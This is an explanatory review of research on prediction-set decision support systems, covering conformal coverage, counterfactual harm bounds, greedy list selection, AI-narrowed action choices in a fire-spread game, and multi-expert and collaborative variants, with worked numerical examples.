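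Because coverage is guaranteed only on average, a strict system can leave the expert no choice in the cases where the list is wrong most often. Suppose that half of the lists have one label and contain the truth 84% of the time, while the longer ones contain it 96% of the time. Overall coverage is then 90%, but the one-label lists are wrong 16% of the time. The search for α counts these misses, so they don't necessarily make the system a bad one. But a hospital would misjudge the system if it read "90% coverage" as a promise about every list. Hullman (2024), in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, warns that the nuances of such guarantees are easily lost when they are applied in medicine. A doctor using a strict system doesn't have to interpret the guarantee, though whoever approves the system still has to understand it.

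Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that the value of prediction sets for human decisions "remains elusive", because coverage has no clear relation to what people want from a decision or how they make it. They compare the sets with calibrated probabilities, which match how often each label turns out to be right. For an ideal decision maker, a set computed from such probabilities cannot be more useful than the probabilities, because the decision maker could work out the set from them. The set also omits how likely each label is.

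The case for a strict system depends on people falling short of this ideal. The earlier experiment on income predictions provides some evidence that they do, since people who saw the model's confidence did not make more accurate decisions. But Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez did not show their participants the classifier's probabilities. With those probabilities on screen and all 16 labels available, the same people might have done as well as they did with the strict lists.

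## Harm from restricted choice, and later versions of the system

An expert who must choose from a list will be wrong whenever the list omits the true label, even in cases the expert would have got right alone. A system can cause such errors and still raise average accuracy, as long as it prevents more errors than it causes, but a patient who gets a wrong diagnosis because of the system is still harmed. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Suhas Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez give designers a way to limit how often a system causes such harm.

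### Counting the harm

A system causes counterfactual harm in a case if the expert answers correctly alone but would have answered wrongly with the system. This definition starts from unaided answers, which designers can collect before anyone uses the system. An earlier definition by Richens and colleagues starts from the answers experts give with the system and compares them with the answers they would have given alone. To measure harm under that definition, designers would have to let experts use the system and risk causing harm.

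An expert cannot judge the same case afresh both with and without the system, so the researchers again rely on counterfactual monotonicity. An expert working alone is in effect choosing from the full list of labels. Under this assumption, an expert who picks the true label from the full list would also pick it from any prediction set that contains it. If the set omits the true label, a strict system prevents the expert from choosing it. Harm is therefore the share of cases in which the expert would be right alone but the true label is missing from the set.

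Suppose an expert working alone is right in 76 of 100 cases, and the system's lists omit the true label in five cases. If the expert would have been right alone in three of those five, the system causes harm in 3% of cases. In the other 95, the expert is right alone in 73 and stays right with the system. The expert alone gets the remaining 22 wrong. If the expert chooses the right label from the shorter list in 12 of them, accuracy rises from 76% to 85%, because the system gains 12 correct answers and loses three.

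The researchers also derive limits on harm under the weaker interventional form, which compares only averages. Under this form, a list that contains the true label might help some people and mislead others. The people it misleads are among those who fail with the list, and on average no more people fail with the list than without it. The extra harm is therefore at most the share of cases in which the expert is wrong alone and the list contains the true label. The example has 22 such cases, so harm lies between 3% and 25%. The researchers often found similarly wide ranges in their data. With one classifier, the upper limit was about 23% at every threshold, which is of little use to a designer.

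### Keeping harm below a chosen bound

To limit harm, the designer picks the highest acceptable rate and applies conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction to errors other than missing labels. For each threshold, the program counts the calibration cases in which the unaided expert was right and the list lacks the true label. It adds one to this count, as if the next case were certain to be harmful, and divides by the number of cases plus one. The lowest threshold at which the result stays within the bound is acceptable, and so is every higher threshold. With 100 calibration cases, the counts might look like this:

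| Threshold | Lists without the true label | Expert right alone in these cases | Rate compared with the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 13 | 8 | 9/101 = 8.9% |
| 0.75 | 7 | 4 | 5/101 = 4.95% |
| 0.80 | 5 | 3 | 4/101 = 3.96% |
| 0.97 | 1 | 0 | 1/101 = 0.99% |

A 5% bound allows every threshold in the table except 0.60, while a 1% bound allows only 0.97. Like coverage, the guarantee is an average over calibration sets and new cases, but tuning the threshold is less likely to invalidate it. Raising the threshold only adds labels to the lists, so it cannot increase this kind of harm. A designer can therefore search the acceptable range for the most accurate threshold, even on the same data, without breaking the guarantee.

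The researchers tested the method on 1,200 photographs at three levels of visual noise, using five classifiers and unaided answers from 145 people. Every system that restricted choice caused some harm. On the noisiest photographs, where people alone were right 77% of the time, the most accurate systems exceeded a 1% limit on harm. They seem to have exceeded it only narrowly, since the researchers also report that thresholds with harm close to 1% gave the highest accuracy. On the clearer photographs, there was hardly any conflict between raising accuracy and limiting harm. Most of these accuracy figures come from a multinomial logit model, but the real choices of the 2,751 participants in the earlier study showed the same trade-off.

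The method treats all mistakes as equally bad, although missing a tumour is worse than missing a harmless cyst. A bound on average harm could also hide harm that falls mainly on one group of patients. The researchers acknowledge both limitations. A bound strict enough to prevent the three losses in the example might also prevent some of the 12 gains, which raises the ethical question of whether an error that the system causes is worse than one it could have prevented.

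### Lists that beat the conformal ones

Conformal prediction adds labels in the order of the classifier's scores, so if truck scores highest, every list with any labels on it includes truck. De Toni and colleagues show that the most helpful list may break this order. In a version of their example with familiar labels, the classifier correctly gives a photograph a 40% chance of showing a truck, 35% a pick-up and 25% a car. When it is a truck, experts guess at random among the three. When it is a pick-up, they say pick-up 60% of the time and truck 40%, and never car. When it is a car, they say car 60% of the time and truck 40%, and never pick-up. Rescaling these answers gives the expected accuracy with each list:

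| List shown | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| {truck} | 0.40 × 1 | 40% |
| {truck, pick-up} | 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.60 | 41% |
| {truck, pick-up, car} | 0.40 × 0.33 + 0.35 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.60 | 49% |
| {pick-up, car} | 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 | 60% |

The best list leaves out the most likely label, "truck". Experts are bad at recognising trucks and often mistake other vehicles for them, so removing that label makes them right about everything else. No value of α can produce this list. It also causes harm in 13% of all cases, because experts working alone correctly identify a third of the trucks, and with this list they get all of those wrong. A designer with a 5% bound on harm would have to reject it.

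Finding the best list is hard in general. De Toni and colleagues prove this with a classic network problem: finding the largest group of points that are all directly connected to each other. They turn each point into a label and suppose that experts never confuse two labels whose points are connected. The best achievable accuracy then gives the size of the largest group, so a fast way to find the best list would also solve the network problem.

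They also prove that, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1/n of the best possible accuracy, where n is the number of labels. Showing only the classifier's top label already guarantees 1/n, because the most likely of 16 labels, for example, has a probability of at least 1/16. But this is a worst-case result, and it matters mainly when there are many labels. With 16 labels, a computer can check all 65,535 possible lists, but with 50 there are about a thousand trillion.

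De Toni and colleagues therefore propose a greedy algorithm, which builds each list one label at a time and makes the best immediate choice at each step. It estimates a list's accuracy as in the table, from the classifier's probabilities and the experts' confusion matrix.

1. Rank the labels by the classifier's score.
2. Take the top label, then the top two, then the top three, and so on up to all of them. For each of these groups, start with an empty list and keep adding whichever label from the group gives the highest estimated accuracy, until the list contains the whole group.
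3. Show the list with the highest estimate among all those tried.

Each group, once complete, is one of the lists that conformal prediction could produce, so the greedy list never has a lower estimated accuracy than the conformal one. The greedy algorithm can still miss the best list, as it does in the truck example. Truck is the best single label, so the algorithm adds it first whenever it has a choice and never evaluates {pick-up, car}. It shows all three labels instead, with an accuracy of 49%.

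This seems to be rare, because in the experiments the greedy algorithm did as well as checking every list. On artificial tasks with ten labels, it raised the accuracy of simulated experts by 0.9 to 4.8 percentage points over the best of four conformal methods, and the weakest experts gained most. In one of these tests, its lists were longer overall but much less likely to include both the true label and the label experts most often confuse it with.

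The gains from greedy lists over conformal lists were smaller on the 16-category photographs. On the noisiest photographs, simulated experts reached 87.4% accuracy with greedy lists and 86.0% with conformal lists, compared with 60.3% without a list. On the clearest photographs, the two kinds of list performed equally well. The simulated experts chose exactly as the algorithm assumes, so the 1.4-point gain could easily disappear with real people.

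### From labels to actions

Some decisions are made in sequence, and each one changes what happens next. A firefighter who puts out one fire affects where others spread, and no calibration set can record the correct move at each step. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Stratis Tsirtsis and colleagues still require people to choose from a restricted set, but they replace the classifier with an AI agent, a program that can make the whole sequence of decisions itself.

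At each step the agent rates every possible move, and the system rescales the ratings so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The person can choose only moves rated within a fixed distance of the highest. With rescaled ratings of 1.00, 0.95, 0.86 and 0, a distance of 0.10 leaves two moves and a distance of 0.15 leaves three. At a distance of 0 the agent in effect decides alone, and at 1 the person can make any move. The system does not use conformal prediction, and it does not guarantee that the allowed moves include the one that is actually best.

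The designer has to find the best distance by testing different ones on people, and each test takes a whole game. To reduce the number of tests, the system adds a small random amount to the rating of every move except the best, because otherwise a tiny change in distance could suddenly add a move to the list. The chance of showing each list then changes gradually with distance, and so do people's average results, so if one distance works badly, nearby distances cannot be much better. The search tests the middle of each half of the range, drops any part that does much worse than the best, splits what is left and repeats with more games.

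The researchers prove that the search gets closer to the best distance as the number of games grows, provided they give it a correct limit on how steeply results can change. Their proof gives a limit of more than 1.5 million for the settings in their study, but they ran the search with a limit of 150. The guarantee therefore applies only if results change far less steeply than the proof allows. This may well be true, since the search did find the best distance in the recorded games.

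The study had 1,600 participants, who each played ten games on a map of 100 forest tiles. At every step they put out one burning tile, and the fire then spread at random to neighbouring tiles. Their score was the number of healthy tiles left at the end, but the researchers measured performance by counting the tiles that caught fire, with slightly less weight on later ones. On this measure, participants who used the system at its best distance, around 0.1, did 29.65% better than those who played without help, losing roughly 30% fewer tiles, and 2.31% better than the agent alone.

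Beating the agent is the more striking result, because the agent was much better at the game than people were. Replacing the participants with the agent would have achieved most of the improvement, but not all of it. The 2.31% may be a little too high, because the researchers picked the best distance using the same games in which they measured its advantage. But participants also beat the agent at several other distances, so a lucky choice of distance is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one toy game, and that varying the distance with the situation might work better.

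### Several experts, and experts who keep the last word

Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, keep the forced choice and the multinomial logit model but use a team of experts. Each expert first answers without help. The system uses the experts' confusion matrices to work out how strongly these answers support each label in the prediction set, and picks the label with the most support. It then selects the experts whose first answers favour that label, asks them to choose again from the prediction set, and takes a majority vote. Because the selected experts already lean towards one label, much of the decision is made before the vote.

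In simulations based on real people's answers to the CIFAR-10H photographs, teams of five were right 98.1% to 98.5% of the time. Paat and Shen report 96.6% to 97.7% for the 2023 system with one expert. However, Straitouri and colleagues had reported 98.7% to 99.0% for that system on the same collection, so it is unclear how much the extra experts add. Paat and Shen also set α below 0.2% instead of searching for the best value, so the lists almost always contained the true label but included about four to six of the ten labels. They assume that experts make mistakes independently, which is doubtful when a blurred photograph misleads everyone.

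Other researchers drop the forced choice. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) let the expert propose a list first. The AI then removes unlikely labels and adds ones the expert may have missed. The designer chooses how often the AI may remove the true label from a list that contained it, which they also call counterfactual harm, and how often it may fail to add a true label that the expert missed. The AI applies one threshold to labels on the expert's list and another to the rest, and they prove that this gives the shortest lists on average for these error rates.

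This kind of harm concerns the expert's list, not a final answer. It is measured as a share of the cases in which the expert's list had the true label, so three losses among 76 such cases count as 3.9%. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez would divide the three losses by all 100 cases and get 3%. Noorani and colleagues do not test whether people make better decisions with the final list.

In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) have the person and the AI exchange lists and messages for as long as the person likes before the person gives a final answer. Once the true answer is known, the program makes the AI's lists more inclusive if they broke one of the chosen rules and slightly less inclusive if they did not. Over many problems, this keeps the AI's error rates close to the chosen targets, whatever people do. The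 method doesn't need a model of the expert or an assumption of monotonicity, but it does need the true answer after every problem. The guarantee covers the AI's lists, not the person's accuracy.

Fifty people tested the method by estimating how many shapes were in a cluttered image they saw for one second, giving each estimate as a range of three numbers. In one group, participants whose first range contained the right number abandoned it in 35.3% of cases when the AI's list left it out, and in 5.1% when the list included it. A strict system would have forced them to abandon it whenever the list left it out. Because participants were free to disagree, they kept most of their correct answers, but this freedom also limited the benefit. In another group, participants who had missed the right number found it in only 35.8% of cases when the list included it. Some of these differences may arise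 because the AI makes more mistakes on images that people also find hard.

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when a perfectly rational person can be sure of benefiting from an AI's predictions without knowing how accurate they are. Their setting involves neither prediction sets nor a forced choice. A person who knew the predictions' accuracy would benefit from any new information in them. Without that knowledge, the person can be sure of a gain if the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors do not tend to coincide with the person's own. If the errors do tend to coincide, the AI has to be more accurate, or the person less accurate, for a gain to be certain. Byun and Wilder compared forecasts by people and by language models and found that their errors tended to coincide. Prompting the models to consider what others might have missed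 reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it.

The 2023 system avoids this uncertainty by measuring the classifier on cases with known answers, but such cases may not exist for a new scientific question. Overlapping errors would also affect this system. If the lists tend to omit the true label in cases that people also get wrong, requiring experts to choose from the lists does less harm, because they lose fewer right answers. But the lists also help less, because they fail in the cases where experts most need them.
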